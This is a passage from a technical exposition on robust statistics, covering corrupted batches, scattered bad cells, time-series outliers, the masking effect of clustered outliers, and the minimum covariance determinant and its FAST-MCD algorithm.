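Packing the bad points into fewer blocks also reduces the error when the estimator does not break down. Suppose the good data are normal with standard deviation 1, and the 30 bad points lie far to the right. They shift the ordinary median by about 0.039. If they spoil only two of the 50 blocks, they shift the median of means by about 0.012. The spoiled share is slightly higher, at 4 per cent rather than 3, but the good block averages have a standard deviation of only 1/√20, or about 0.22, so a given share of bad values shifts their median less.

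### Learning from untrusted batches

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, show how far this gain can go for data that take a limited number of values, such as words. Their motivating case is a phone keyboard that learns from millions of users which word a given typing error stands for. Each user supplies too little data to learn from alone, and some users may be trying to embarrass the company.

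In this model, every source supplies a batch of at least k observations. A fraction 1 − ε of the sources are honest, and each of these draws independently from its own distribution, which lies within η of the target p. The distance between distributions p and q is ‖p − q‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities they assign. The contamination is adaptive, so the other sources may send anything.

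Coin tosses show why batches help. Suppose a tenth of the sources are dishonest and each source reports a single toss. If the true probability of heads is 0.444 and the dishonest sources all report heads, about half of all reports will be heads. The same happens if the true probability is 0.556 and they all report tails. The two cases can't be told apart from the reports, so no method can guarantee an error below 0.056, however many sources there are.

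If each source instead reports 100 tosses of the same coin, an honest source's share of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Coins with heads probabilities of 0.444 and 0.556 then produce batches that differ by more than two standard deviations, and changing a tenth of the batches cannot hide that. The dishonest sources can hide a difference of only about 0.014, which leaves an unavoidable error of 0.007. This error is 0.14 standard deviations of a batch average, the same multiple that limits the median's accuracy at ε = 0.1.

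The general argument compares distributions of whole batches. If two distributions differ by a small amount α for single observations, their distributions over batches of k observations differ by order α√k. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the batches can change the distribution of batches by only about ε. The adversary can therefore hide only differences with α√k ≲ ε, so the error falls from order ε to order ε/√k.

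Qiao and Valiant prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. With probability greater than one half, no estimate p̂ can achieve

‖p − p̂‖₁ < 2η + ε/√(2k)

even with infinitely many batches. As in the coin example, their proof constructs two cases that nobody can tell apart, with targets that differ by twice the bound.

The term 2η does not shrink as batches grow, because it comes from differences among honest sources. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, it is the larger term once each source supplies 13 observations. Beyond that, longer batches help little unless the analyst can reduce or model the differences between sources.

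The early algorithms were slow. One provably achieves an error of order η + ε/√k when ε is below 1/900. It estimates the probability of every subset of values and then finds a distribution that fits all the estimates, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional value. A second algorithm avoids the subsets, but its running time grows exponentially with the batch size, and it requires all honest sources to share exactly the same distribution. Qiao and Valiant left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could match the optimal error. In 2020 Ayush Jain and Alon Orlitsky gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose error exceeds the optimal order by at most a factor of about √log(1/ε).

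These theorems assume that corruption is confined to some of the batches. If an attacker can insert one false observation into every user's data, no batch can be trusted and the theorems no longer apply.

### Bad cells scattered through a table

The same problem arises with the cells and rows of a table. Classical robust methods for several variables treat each row as a unit and assume that most rows are clean. If each cell is corrupted independently with probability ε, a row of d cells is clean with probability (1 − ε)^d. With ε = 5 per cent and d = 20, about 64 per cent of rows contain at least one corrupted cell. In a table with 1,000 such rows, about 1,000 corrupted cells would affect about 640 rows if scattered independently, but only 50 if they filled complete rows.

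Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues (2009), in *Propagation of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, calculate that clean rows become a minority from 14 columns when 5 per cent of cells are bad, and from 69 columns when 1 per cent are. They prove that this matters for affine equivariant estimators, whose estimates transform along with the data when the analyst rescales the columns or mixes them linearly. The minimum covariance determinant is one of them. A broad class of such estimators breaks down once the share of bad cells in each column exceeds

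1 − (1/2)^(1/d)

which is 29 per cent for two columns, 7 per cent for ten and about 3 per cent for twenty.

The proof relies on mixing columns to spread bad values. Alqallaf and colleagues give the example of two columns in which 30 per cent of the cells are bad. Each column still has a clear majority of good values. But if every new column is a weighted sum of the old ones, a new value is clean only when both old cells were, which happens 49 per cent of the time. Another 42 per cent of the new values contain one bad cell, and 9 per cent contain two. An affine equivariant estimator must give equivalent answers before and after the mixing, so it cannot benefit from the good majorities in the original columns.

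In a simulation with 100 rows, 15 columns and 15 per cent bad cells, more than nine rows in ten contained at least one bad cell. As the bad values became more extreme, the error of the minimum covariance determinant grew without bound, while each column's median hardly changed.

Column medians ignore the relations between columns, so they give no special protection against a row whose values are ordinary individually but unusual in combination. As a compromise, Alqallaf and colleagues suggest applying an affine equivariant method to a few columns at a time and combining the results. Smaller groups of columns protect better against scattered corrupted cells but worse against unusual combinations.

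Both kinds of damage can occur together, as in one of their models, where some rows are entirely bad and cells in the remaining rows go bad independently. If 5 per cent of all cells are bad, split between the two kinds as they propose, about 41 per cent of rows with 20 columns contain at least one bad cell. Row-based methods can still cope with that, but only narrowly. An analyst who knows only that 5 per cent of cells are bad cannot tell whether 5, 41 or 64 per cent of rows are affected. The analyst needs to check how the errors are spread across a sample of rows.

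### Subjects measured several times

Medical studies often measure the same people repeatedly. Each person's measurements depend on one another even when they are all correct, while measurements from different people are independent, so the person is the obvious unit for counting corruption.

Lopuhaä, Gares and Ruiz-Gazen (2022), in *S-estimation in Linear Models with Structured Covariance Matrices*, develop a robust method on this basis. It applies when every subject has the same number of measurements. The analyst treats all the measurements of subject i as one vector and computes its Mahalanobis distance dᵢ from the values that the model predicts. The covariance matrix in this distance describes how a person's correct measurements vary together, for example by letting the correlation fade as the time between visits grows. An S-estimator then chooses the model coefficients and the covariance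 matrix V to

minimise det V, subject to (1/n) Σ ρ(dᵢ) ≤ b₀

where n is the number of subjects. The function ρ, which has nothing to do with the correlation above, starts at zero, rises with distance and stays at a maximum a₀ beyond some point.

The ratio b₀/a₀ determines the breakdown point. A subject far from the fitted model adds a₀ to the sum, however extreme its measurements are. The fit can meet the constraint without including such subjects as long as their share is below b₀/a₀. Above that share, it has to stretch to include some of them. Raising the ratio above one half would not help, because the fit could then match a bad minority and exclude the good majority. The ratio also affects how precise the estimates are on clean data, so choosing it means balancing robustness against precision.

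In a study of 100 patients with four measurements each, 50 bad measurements are 12.5 per cent of the data. If they belong to 50 different patients, half the subjects are bad, which is enough to break any estimator of this kind. If they fill the records of 13 patients, only 13 per cent of subjects are bad, which the method can easily tolerate. A laboratory error that affects one visit for every patient would be much worse than a few patients with useless records, even though it might produce fewer wrong numbers in total.

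### One outlier in a time series

A single time series has no independent subjects to count. The simplest model of one is the first-order autoregression

Yₜ = θYₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where θ lies between −1 and 1 and measures persistence, and eₜ is new noise at each step. Least squares estimates θ by dividing the sum of the products YₜYₜ₋₁ by the sum of the squares Yₜ₋₁². If someone adds a large error ζ to one value, the sum of squares grows like ζ², but the sum of products grows only like ζ. The estimate therefore tends to zero as ζ grows, whatever the true θ is.

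The usual definition of breakdown does not cover this failure, because zero is in the middle of the range of θ and the estimate has gone neither to infinity nor to an edge of the range. Genton and Lucas (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, instead define breakdown as a loss of information about the clean series. They consider every clean series that the model allows and collect the resulting estimates. Without outliers, these estimates fill the whole range of θ. The estimator has broken down if large enough outliers shrink this set until its overlap with the original range has zero length. For least squares, one such outlier shrinks the set to the single point zero.

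This definition revises the one they published in 2003. Davies and Gather had pointed out that the older version could assign a breakdown point of one to an estimator that a single outlier made useless.

Genton and Lucas then study outliers at random times, with size ζ and random sign. If a fraction p of the values have such outliers and the noise has variance 1, least squares converges in large samples to

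θ / (1 + p(1 − θ²)ζ²)

With θ = 0.8, p = 0.05 and ζ = 10, that is 0.29. Least squares has a breakdown point of zero here. Least median of squares, which minimises the median squared error, has a breakdown point of 22.1 per cent, and deepest regression, which in this model is the median of the ratios Yₜ/Yₜ₋₁, has one of 50 per cent. Both robust methods have a breakdown point of 50 per cent in ordinary regression, so a ranking made for independent data does not carry over to this model.

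The figures for scattered outliers also don't apply to a run of them. If a badly calibrated sensor adds the same large error to m consecutive values, m − 1 of the products of neighboring values contain two bad values. As the error grows, the least-squares estimate of θ then tends to (m − 1)/m rather than zero. A run of ten makes pure noise look like a highly persistent series with θ = 0.9.

The information-based definition also has a weakness, because the breakdown point depends on which clean series the analyst allows. Genton and Lucas acknowledge that the breakdown point of least squares rises from zero to one if the model includes θ = 1 and θ = −1, because the estimate can still separate those cases from the rest.

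### Runs and blocks of outliers in time and space

Many analyses of dependent data rely on pairs of observations a fixed distance apart. The autocovariance at lag h, for example, measures how values h steps apart vary together. Each value away from the ends of the series belongs to two such pairs, with the values h steps before and after it. Corrupting a quarter of the values can therefore spoil half of the pairs.

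*Robust estimation in time series with long and short memory properties* (Reisen and Fajardo, 2011) describes how Ma and Genton built this into a temporal breakdown point, which assumes that outliers have the worst possible positions as well as the worst possible values. No autocovariance estimator can have a temporal breakdown point above 25 per cent. Ma and Genton's robust estimator reaches this limit by replacing variances with a measure of spread that tolerates 50 per cent of bad values.

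The limit applies to outliers in the worst positions, and a run of consecutive outliers is far from the worst case. A series of 1,000 values has 999 pairs at lag one. Isolated outliers can spoil 500 of those pairs if there are 250 of them, while a run of the same length spoils only 251 because most of the bad values are paired with each other.

Gierse and Fried (2024), in *Nonparametric directional variogram estimation in the presence of outlier blocks*, study the same effect in spatial data, where clouds can ruin a whole region of a satellite image. They estimate the variogram, which is the variance of the difference between values at two places a given distance apart. Their method groups neighbouring values into vectors and applies the minimum covariance determinant to them, which estimates the variogram at several distances at once.

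For 50 points in a line and distances up to four steps, there are 46 overlapping vectors of five values, and 21 bad vectors are enough to cause breakdown. A block of 17 consecutive outliers spoils 21 vectors, so the breakdown point for a block is 34 per cent. An isolated outlier can spoil five vectors, so the guarantee against scattered outliers covers only 8.4 per cent of the points.

Which estimator is better depends on how the outliers are arranged. Gierse and Fried compared their estimators with an older one by Genton, which treats each distance separately, on simulated 15-by-15 grids. In one setting, a block of outliers covered 15 per cent of the grid, with values averaging three units above the good data. At a distance of four steps east–west, Genton's estimator was too high by 1.25 on average, and the best of the new estimators by 0.17. The true variogram in this model levels off at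 2. Genton's estimator did better when outliers at random positions made up 15 per cent or more of the grid.

Breakdown points alone would not have predicted the result for blocks. In the example with 50 points, Genton's estimator tolerates a corrupted block of up to about 38 per cent of the data, slightly more than the new estimator does, but its bias is already large for much smaller blocks.

Gierse and Fried also used a satellite image of the Amazon forest in which a quality record identifies the cloudy pixels. With those pixels included, their estimates stayed closer than Genton's to the estimates from the clear pixels alone. This check is useful, but it covers only one image of 60 by 60 pixels.

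An analyst who knows exactly which times are bad can still miscount the prediction errors they affect. Yang and Sandberg (2026), in *Subsample-Based Estimation under Dynamic Contamination*, consider methods that delete outliers from a time series and fit the model to the remaining prediction errors. The prediction error at time t + 1 uses the value at time t, so a bad value at time t still affects that error after time t is deleted from the fit.

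One simulation used a first-order autoregression of two variables over 500 time points, with errors of size 10 in 5 per cent of the records. The positions of the corrupted time points were supplied. Fitting the model without those points left a bias of 0.71 in the coefficients, which have a combined size of 1.03 on the same scale. Leaving out the time point after each outlier as well reduced the bias to 0.004, about the same as with clean data.

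In general, an autoregression that uses the last q values requires deleting the q times after each outlier as well as the outlier itself. In models with a moving-average part, where past noise also enters the current value, an outlier's effect fades geometrically but never disappears completely. For a moving-average model with the same outliers, the bias was 0.59 after deleting only the outliers, 0.16 after also deleting the five times following each one, and 0.06 after deleting the nine times following each one.

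This correction applies to recording errors. If a shock hits the system itself, later values of an autoregression respond to it in the normal way and their prediction errors are not corrupted, so deleting the time of the shock is enough.

Clustered errors require fewer extra deletions. In the simulated autoregression, 25 isolated recording errors require removing up to 50 time points, while a run of 25 requires removing only 26.

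## Why a tight cluster of outliers is hard to see

In a table with many columns, the hard part of removing clustered errors is finding them. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances become less effective at detecting them as the outliers get closer together. In *Identification of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, Rocke and Woodruff (1996) prove this for a single cluster in a few lines of algebra.

### Distances in a contaminated sample

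Suppose the good points are normal in p dimensions, with centre 0 and covariance matrix I. The bad points, a fraction ε of the data, are also normal, but their centre is η units along the first axis and their covariance matrix is λI. If λ = 1, they are shift outliers, which have the same spread as the good data, and if λ = 0, they all lie at a single point. Putting the cluster on the first axis loses no generality, because rotating or rescaling the data doesn't change Mahalanobis distances.

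The mean of the mixture lies at εη on the first axis, and its covariance matrix is

(1 − ε)I + ελI + ε(1 − ε)η² e₁e₁ᵀ

where e₁ is the unit vector along that axis. The first two terms average the spreads of the two groups. The third comes from the gap between their centres and affects only the first axis. Writing a for 1 − ε + ελ, the variance is a + ε(1 − ε)η² along the first axis and a along each of the others.

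A squared Mahalanobis distance adds up, axis by axis, the squared deviation from the mean divided by the variance. Its expected values are

good point: (1 + ε²η²) / (a + ε(1 − ε)η²) + (p − 1)/a

bad point: (λ + (1 − ε)²η²) / (a + ε(1 − ε)η²) + λ(p − 1)/a

When η is large, it cancels out:

good point: ε/(1 − ε) + (p − 1)/a

bad point: (1 − ε)/ε + λ(p − 1)/a

These limits account for the masking in the earlier sixteen-point example, where the four outliers made up a quarter of the data. For a tight cluster of that size, (1 − ε)/ε is 3, which corresponds to a distance of 1.73. The outliers' actual distances were 1.40 to 1.83.

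The mean of the two averages, weighted by group size, is always exactly p, so anything that lowers the average for the bad points raises it for the good points. The table gives both averages for p = 20 and a distant cluster, with the good points first.

| Share of outliers | All on one spot (λ = 0) | Half the variance (λ = 0.5) | Shift outliers (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 19.6 and 32.3 | 19.3 and 42.0 | 19.0 and 51.3 |
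| 10% | 21.2 and 9.0 | 20.1 and 19.0 | 19.1 and 28.0 |
| 30% | 27.6 and 2.3 | 22.8 and 13.5 | 19.4 and 21.3 |

When 10 per cent of the data lies at one distant spot, these outliers are closer to the estimated centre than nearly 99 per cent of the good points. An analyst who deletes the most remote points will therefore delete good ones.

For λ = 0, the order reverses at ε = 1/(p + 1), where (1 − ε)/ε equals p. This fraction is a third of the data in two dimensions but only 4.8 per cent in twenty. The usual cutoff, the 97.5 per cent quantile, fails at an even smaller fraction. In twenty dimensions it is a squared distance of 34.2, and a distant point mass exceeds it only if it makes up less than 2.8 per cent of the data.

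A cluster doesn't have to be very tight to blend in. Rocke and Woodruff also derive the value of λ at which good and bad points have the same average distance:

λ₀ = (1 − ε)((p + 1)ε − 1) / ( ε(p − (p + 1)ε) )

In twenty dimensions this is 0.55 at 10 per cent contamination and 0.90 at 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, outliers with just a tenth less variance than the good data have the same average distance as the good data.

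Shift outliers always have a larger average squared distance than good points as long as they are a minority, but the difference can be too small to use. At 30 per cent contamination it is 1.9, while the squared distances within each group have a standard deviation of about √(2(p − 1)), or 6.2. A randomly chosen outlier is then farther out than a randomly chosen good point only about 59 per cent of the time. The difference does not depend on p, but the standard deviation grows with it, so the two groups overlap more with each added variable.

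### What a good estimate of the spread would change

The outliers would be easy to detect if the analyst knew the centre and covariance matrix of the good data. In twenty dimensions, squared distances computed from that centre and covariance matrix average 141 for shift outliers 11 units away, compared with 20 for the good points.

Rocke and Woodruff also prove which outliers are hardest to detect in this favourable case. If the cluster has covariance matrix Ω, its average squared distance from the true centre is η² plus the sum of Ω's eigenvalues. For a cluster of fixed overall size, meaning a fixed product of the eigenvalues, this sum is smallest when the eigenvalues are all equal. For example, in two dimensions, variances of 1 and 1 add up to 2, while variances of 4 and ¼ have the same product but add up to 4.25. The hardest outliers to detect therefore have the same shape as the good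 data, which is why Rocke and Woodruff use shift outliers as their main test case.

Exact point masses are the hardest outliers to find by ordinary distances, but a search for duplicate rows catches them immediately. Rocke and Woodruff's algorithm deletes duplicates first. Comparing points in pairs also exposes near-copies, because two good points in twenty dimensions are typically about 6.3 units apart. This check misses shift outliers, which are as far from one another as good points are.

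Tight clusters can also be detected by direction. Seen from the overall mean, the good points lie in all directions, while the points of a tight cluster all lie in the same direction. Juan and Prieto, in *Using Angles to Identify Concentrated Multivariate Outliers*, standardise the data with the ordinary mean and covariance, project every point onto a sphere, and look for a gap between angles that is too wide to be chance. They tested this on samples of 200 points in twenty dimensions, where 10 per cent of the points formed a cluster 11.2 units away with a tenth of the good data's standard deviation. Four programs based on robust distances succeeded in at most two samples out of 100, while the angle method found every outlier in all 1,000 samples. Juan and Prieto recommend using it alongside distances, because outliers that surround the data evenly can lie far out without changing the distribution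 of angles.

### One cluster against several

Rocke and Woodruff also simulated what happens when the same number of outliers forms more than one group. They generated 400 points in twenty dimensions and put the outliers into one, two or four clusters, or placed each outlier in its own random direction. Each cluster had the same spread as the good data, and its centre lay at twice the radius that contains almost all the good points, so the two hardly overlapped. Rocke and Woodruff call outliers at this distance "close".

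They gave their own robust search algorithm 1,600 seconds per dataset and counted a run as a success if it flagged at least 90 per cent of the outliers. The table shows their predicted success rates.

| Share of outliers | One cluster | Two clusters | Four clusters | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 35% | 4.1% | 70.4% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 81.9% | 100% |
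| 45% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 13.4% | 100% |

Rocke and Woodruff estimated these rates by fitting a logistic model to the results of 20 trials in each setting. That is too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent, so the smallest figures depend on the model. The overall pattern is much too strong to be an artefact of the fit, and in the scattered case every actual trial succeeded.

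The distance formula helps to explain the pattern. If the outliers form k distant clusters of equal size in different directions, their displacement adds k/ε − 1 to the squared distance of each outlier, instead of the 1/ε − 1 for a single cluster. This is because each cluster inflates the variance only in its own direction and contains only 1/k of the outliers. For shift outliers at 35 per cent contamination, the average squared distance of the outliers exceeds that of the good points by 1.3 with one cluster, 4.2 with two and 9.9 with four. The search algorithm doesn't rely on ordinary distances, so this calculation explains the direction of the effect but not the exact rates.

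Scattered outliers are easy to detect because they inflate the variance about equally in every direction. If they lie 11 units out and make up 35 per cent of the data, their average squared distance, measured with the ordinary mean and covariance, is about 45, against 6 for the good points. Even these estimates would be enough to find most of the outliers.

When Rocke and Woodruff moved a single cluster of outliers twice as far away, predicted success rose to 92.9 per cent at 30 per cent contamination and 44.4 per cent at 35 per cent, but only to 4.6 per cent at 40 per cent. Splitting the outliers into two clusters at the original distance raised it more at all three levels. They also shrank single clusters to the variance λ₀, at which good and bad points have the same average distance. This always made the search harder, though less so when the cluster was far away or the algorithm had more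 time.

A single faulty source can therefore be harder to detect than four unrelated ones that together produce the same number of bad rows.

### How far a tight cluster can bias a robust estimate

Robust estimators limit the influence of distant points, but a concentrated cluster is often still their worst case. An M-estimator of spread, for example, is a weighted covariance matrix that gives distant points less weight and is itself used to measure the distances. Maronna (1993), in *Recent results on robust estimation in multivariate analysis*, applied one to 100 simulated points with ten uncorrelated variables. He then replaced ten of the points with a cluster centred at 2 on every variable, with half the original standard deviation. All the estimated correlations rose above 0.65. The ordinary covariance matrix would put them at about 0.28, so the robust estimator did worse.

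The contamination in this example was just above the estimator's breakdown point of about 1/11. Adrover (1998), in *Minimax Bias-Robust Estimation of the Dispersion Matrix of a Multivariate Distribution*, studies the maximum bias below the breakdown point for M-estimators when the centre is known and the good data are spherical. Adrover measures bias by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix, which should be 1, and proves that, of all possible contaminating distributions, point masses produce the largest ratio. The ratio never falls as the point mass moves outwards. Intuitively, a point mass distorts the sphere most because all its influence is in one direction.

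David Tyler's estimator, which uses only the direction of each point from the centre, has the smallest maximum bias in this class, but its bias still depends heavily on the number of variables. In two dimensions, Adrover's formula gives a ratio of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.18 at 4 per cent contamination. In twenty dimensions, the same contamination can produce a ratio of about 5.5.

A tight cluster of outliers can badly bias even an estimator with a high breakdown point. The minimum volume ellipsoid estimates centre and spread from the smallest ellipsoid that contains half the data, and its breakdown point is about 50 per cent in any dimension. In *The maximum bias of robust covariances*, Yohai and Maronna (1990) calculated its bias when all the outliers sit at a single point, and found that it can be extremely large at contamination levels far below 50 per cent. Tyler's estimator generally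 had a smaller maximum bias, except when the contamination level was very close to its breakdown point of 1/p, where p is the dimension.

This happens because a cluster counts towards the half of the data that the ellipsoid must contain. Suppose 20 per cent of the data sit on one spot. An ellipsoid that leaves them out has to cover 62.5 per cent of the good points, but one that includes them needs only 37.5 per cent. It can therefore be narrower in every direction except the one that points towards the cluster. In twenty dimensions, this reduces the volume so much that, in a large sample, the smallest ellipsoid will include a cluster as far as 50 standard deviations away. The method starts to ignore the outliers only when they are farther away than roughly that distance.

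Maronna describes the same behaviour in a simulation with four variables and 20 per cent of the data at a single point. Of the methods he plotted, a smoother relative of the minimum volume ellipsoid had the smallest error when the cluster was very far away, but the largest error at its worst distance.

Nobody has shown that a point mass is the worst case for every estimator. Juan and Prieto credit Maronna and Yohai with suggesting that concentrated outliers cause the largest bias in general, but Adrover's proof covers M-estimators of spread. For estimates of the centre, *A new projection estimate for multivariate location with minimax bias* (Adrover and Yohai, 2010) identifies point masses as the worst case for the projection median, which combines medians taken along many directions.

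### Outliers in a common plane

In p dimensions, M-estimators of spread have a breakdown point of at most 1/(p + 1), the same fraction at which a distant point mass starts to look more typical than the good data. Tyler (1986), in *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter*, attributes this low limit mainly to outliers that lie in a plane through the centre, where "plane" means any flat subspace with fewer than p dimensions, including a line. A tight cluster is an extreme example because its points lie close to one line through the centre.

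The estimated matrix V satisfies

V = average of u(s) xxᵀ

where x is a point's deviation from the centre, s is its squared distance measured with V, and u is a weight that falls as s rises. The product s·u(s) measures a point's influence, and it never exceeds a cap K. Once the analyst standardises the data with V, the equation requires the contributions to average 1 in each direction, and so p in total. A distant cluster can contribute up to εK in its own direction. If εK is greater than 1, no finite V balances the equation and the estimate grows without limit. Outliers scattered over all directions have to overwhelm the total instead, which takes εK greater than p.

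Too many points at the centre can also break the estimator by making V collapse. For twenty variables, Tyler's results give the breakdown points below. Each is the bad points' share of the sample after they are added to it, so it can exceed one half.

| Cap K | Distant outliers on one line | Distant outliers in all directions | Points piled up at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4.8% | 95% | 4.8% |
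| 40 | 2.5% | 50% | 50% |

With K = 40, the estimator tolerates almost 50 per cent bad data if the outliers share no plane with the centre, but only 2.5 per cent if they line up. Choosing K = 21 nearly doubles the protection against a cluster but gives much less protection against points at the centre.

Tyler shows that copies of one ordinary good point can break the estimator, so the bad points do not have to be outliers. With twenty variables and K = 21, this happens when the copies make up between 9 and 10 per cent of the data. The estimate then flattens towards the line through the copied point instead of growing. Deleting duplicates prevents this failure, but it does not help with distinct points that share a plane.

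Tyler doubts that the low breakdown point is necessarily a defect, because the way the estimator fails is informative. When a single cluster moves outwards and its share is only moderately above 1/K, V grows without limit towards the cluster but stays bounded in every other direction. One eigenvalue much larger than the rest is therefore a warning, and its eigenvector gives the direction in which to look for outliers. Good data with strongly correlated variables can produce the same pattern, so the analyst still has to examine the points along that direction before deleting any.

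## Choosing a robust estimator and computing it

M-estimators of spread can break down when about 1/(p + 1) of the data are contaminated, where p is the number of variables. For twenty variables, that is only 4.8 per cent. Other estimators have a breakdown point near one half for any number of variables. But computing one exactly would require searching an enormous number of subsets or directions, so programs search only some of them and can miss outliers that the exact estimator would resist.

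### Affine equivariance and its price

Most of these estimators are affine equivariant. Suppose an analyst replaces every observation x with Ax + b, where A is any invertible matrix and b any vector. An estimator of centre t and an estimator of spread C are affine equivariant if the new estimates are always

At + b and ACAᵀ

Mahalanobis distances based on such estimates do not change, so measuring in pounds instead of kilograms cannot affect which points look like outliers.

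Affine equivariant estimators have low tolerance for bad cells scattered across many rows, and they can't use robust starting points that are quick to compute, such as the median of each column. Rocke and Woodruff tried an algorithm by Ali Hadi that starts from column medians. It found outliers almost perfectly when they lay along a diagonal not far from the good data, but did much worse after a linear transformation gave the same data an identity covariance matrix. Rocke and Woodruff (2001), in *Discussion of "Multivariate Outlier Detection and Robust Covariance Matrix Estimation"*, found a similar drop with six standard clustering programs. The programs nearly always found well-separated outliers in the original coordinates, but none reached an overall success rate of 50 per cent on transformed data. Good results from a method without affine equivariance may therefore depend on the coordinates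 in which the data were recorded.

### How high the breakdown point can go

Affine equivariance also limits the breakdown point. If no more than p of the n points lie in any one plane of p − 1 dimensions, the breakdown point of an affine equivariant estimator of spread cannot exceed

⌊(n − p + 1)/2⌋ / n

where the brackets mean rounding down. To see why, take the plane through any p of the points and stretch the data away from it by a huge factor. The p points stay where they are and the other n − p move. Now build a dataset that takes half of those others from the original data and half from the stretched data. It differs from each version in only about (n − p)/2 points, but the correct answers for the two versions are very far apart, and no estimate can be close to both. With twenty variables the limit is 40 per cent for 100 observations and 49 per cent for 1,000.

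The minimum volume ellipsoid, S-estimators with suitable constants and the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) can all have breakdown points close to one half in large samples. For the MCD, Hubert and colleagues give the exact value as

min(n − h + 1, h − k) / n

where h is the size of the subset it uses and k is the largest number of observations in any one plane. With n − h + 1 bad points, every subset of size h contains at least one of them. With h − k bad points placed in the most crowded plane, some subset is completely flat and its determinant is zero. For 100 rows, twenty columns and h = 60, the breakdown point is 40 per cent. If one column is zero in half of the rows, k is at least 50 and the breakdown point falls to 10 per cent or less. An analyst should therefore look for columns dominated by one value before relying on the advertised figure.

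In 2001, Rocke and Woodruff qualified the low limit for M-estimators. The equations that define an M-estimator can have several solutions. When the fraction of outliers exceeds 1/(p + 1), the outliers can make one solution diverge, but another may stay bounded. S-estimators satisfy such equations and still have a high breakdown point, because their definition selects the right solution. An M-estimator can therefore work well if its computation starts from a good robust estimate but fail if it starts from the ordinary mean and covariance.

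### The MCD and the concentration step

The MCD looks for the h observations, at least half of the data, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. Their mean estimates the centre, and their covariance matrix, multiplied by a correction factor, estimates the spread. With 200 observations and h = 110 there are more than 10⁵⁸ subsets, so nobody can check them all. Peter Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen published the standard approximate algorithm, FAST-MCD, in 1999. It works as follows:

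1. Draw p + 1 observations at random and compute their mean and covariance matrix. If the determinant is zero, add observations until it is positive.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distances of all n observations from that mean, and keep the h nearest.
3. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of those h observations, measure all n distances again, and keep the h nearest. This is a concentration step, or C-step. Carry out two of them.
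4. Repeat the whole process from many random draws and keep the ten subsets with the lowest determinants.
5. Apply C-steps to these ten until the determinant stops falling, and choose the lowest.

The program then usually discards points beyond a cutoff and computes the mean and covariance of the rest.

A C-step cannot increase the determinant of the covariance matrix. Let T₁ and S₁ be the mean and covariance matrix of the current subset, dividing by h, and let T₂ and S₂ be those of the new one. We measure all distances with S₁. The squared distances of the current subset from T₁ average exactly p. The new subset contains the h points nearest to T₁, so its average is at most p. Measuring from T₂ instead cannot raise this average, because a set's own mean minimises the sum of its squared distances. The average squared distance of the new subset from T₂ is the trace of S₁⁻¹S₂, so the p eigenvalues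 of that matrix have a mean of at most 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, their product, det S₂ / det S₁, is also at most 1.

The determinant stays the same only if the mean and covariance matrix do. There are finitely many subsets, so the steps must end, but they may end at a local minimum.

### How many starts it takes

FAST-MCD starts from p + 1 points because a small subset is more likely to be free of outliers. With p = 20 variables and 30 per cent bad points in a large dataset, 21 random points are all clean with probability 0.7²¹, or about 1 in 1,800. A 95 per cent chance of at least one clean start therefore takes about 5,400 draws. For 110 random points, the probability that all are clean is only about 10⁻¹⁷. The table gives the number of draws for other cases.

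| Bad points | 5 variables | 10 variables | 20 variables | 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 8 | 26 | 220 |
| 20% | 10 | 34 | 320 | 28,000 |
| 30% | 24 | 150 | 5,400 | 6.7 million |
| 40% | 63 | 820 | 140,000 | 3.7 billion |

The exact MCD has nearly the same breakdown point in every cell of this table, but a program that makes a few hundred draws will often get no clean starting subset in the lower-right cells.

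A clean start isn't always necessary, since C-steps can expel scattered outliers. But a clean start can still fail. In twenty dimensions, 21 points barely determine a covariance matrix, so the distances in step 2 are very noisy and the h nearest points may include outliers.

A tight cluster can then trap the search. In twenty dimensions, a distant cluster appears closer to the centre than the good points once it makes up more than about 4.8 per cent of the points used for the estimate. If six points from such a cluster get into a subset of 110, the next C-step tends to bring in the rest of the cluster and remove good points. The determinant still falls at every step, consistent with the theorem, but the estimate gets worse.

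### When the best subset contains the cluster

More starts do not help if the subset with the smallest determinant is contaminated. This can happen for the same reason that a tight cluster attracts the minimum volume ellipsoid. An MCD subset that includes the cluster can leave out good points, which makes the subset narrower in every direction but one.

For a cluster with a tenth of the good data's standard deviation, one can compare the two determinants directly in a large normal sample with h = n/2. The second column below gives the distance, in standard deviations of the good data, below which including the whole cluster gives the smaller determinant. The other columns give FAST-MCD's success rates with such clusters, meaning how often it flagged every outlier, from Juan and Prieto's tests on 100 samples of 200 points in twenty dimensions.

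| Share of outliers | Including the cluster wins up to | Success at distance 11.2 | Success at distance 22.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 76% | 100% |
| 10% | 33 | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 140 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 860 | 0% | 0% |

The calculation fits the simulation well, which suggests that most of these failures come from the MCD's definition rather than from a poor search. The failures do not contradict the MCD's breakdown point, because the MCD excludes the cluster when it is far enough away.

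The problem is much milder with fewer variables. Juan and Prieto scaled their two contamination distances to the number of variables. With 10 per cent contamination at the nearer distance, FAST-MCD succeeded in 98 per cent of samples with five variables, 16 per cent with ten and none with twenty.

A larger h also helps if the cluster is small. At 10 per cent contamination, raising h from half to three quarters of the data lowers the critical distance from 33 to about 18, so the subset size with the highest breakdown point is not always the safest.

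### Looking at the data from many directions

The Stahel–Donoho estimator does not use determinants. It projects the data onto a line and measures how far each point lies from the median, in median absolute deviations. A point's outlyingness is the largest such value over all lines, and the estimator gives points with high outlyingness little or no weight. In Juan and Prieto's simulation, it found all the outliers in every sample at 10 per cent contamination and the larger distance, where FAST-MCD always failed. At 20 per cent contamination, it found them all in only 24 per cent of samples.

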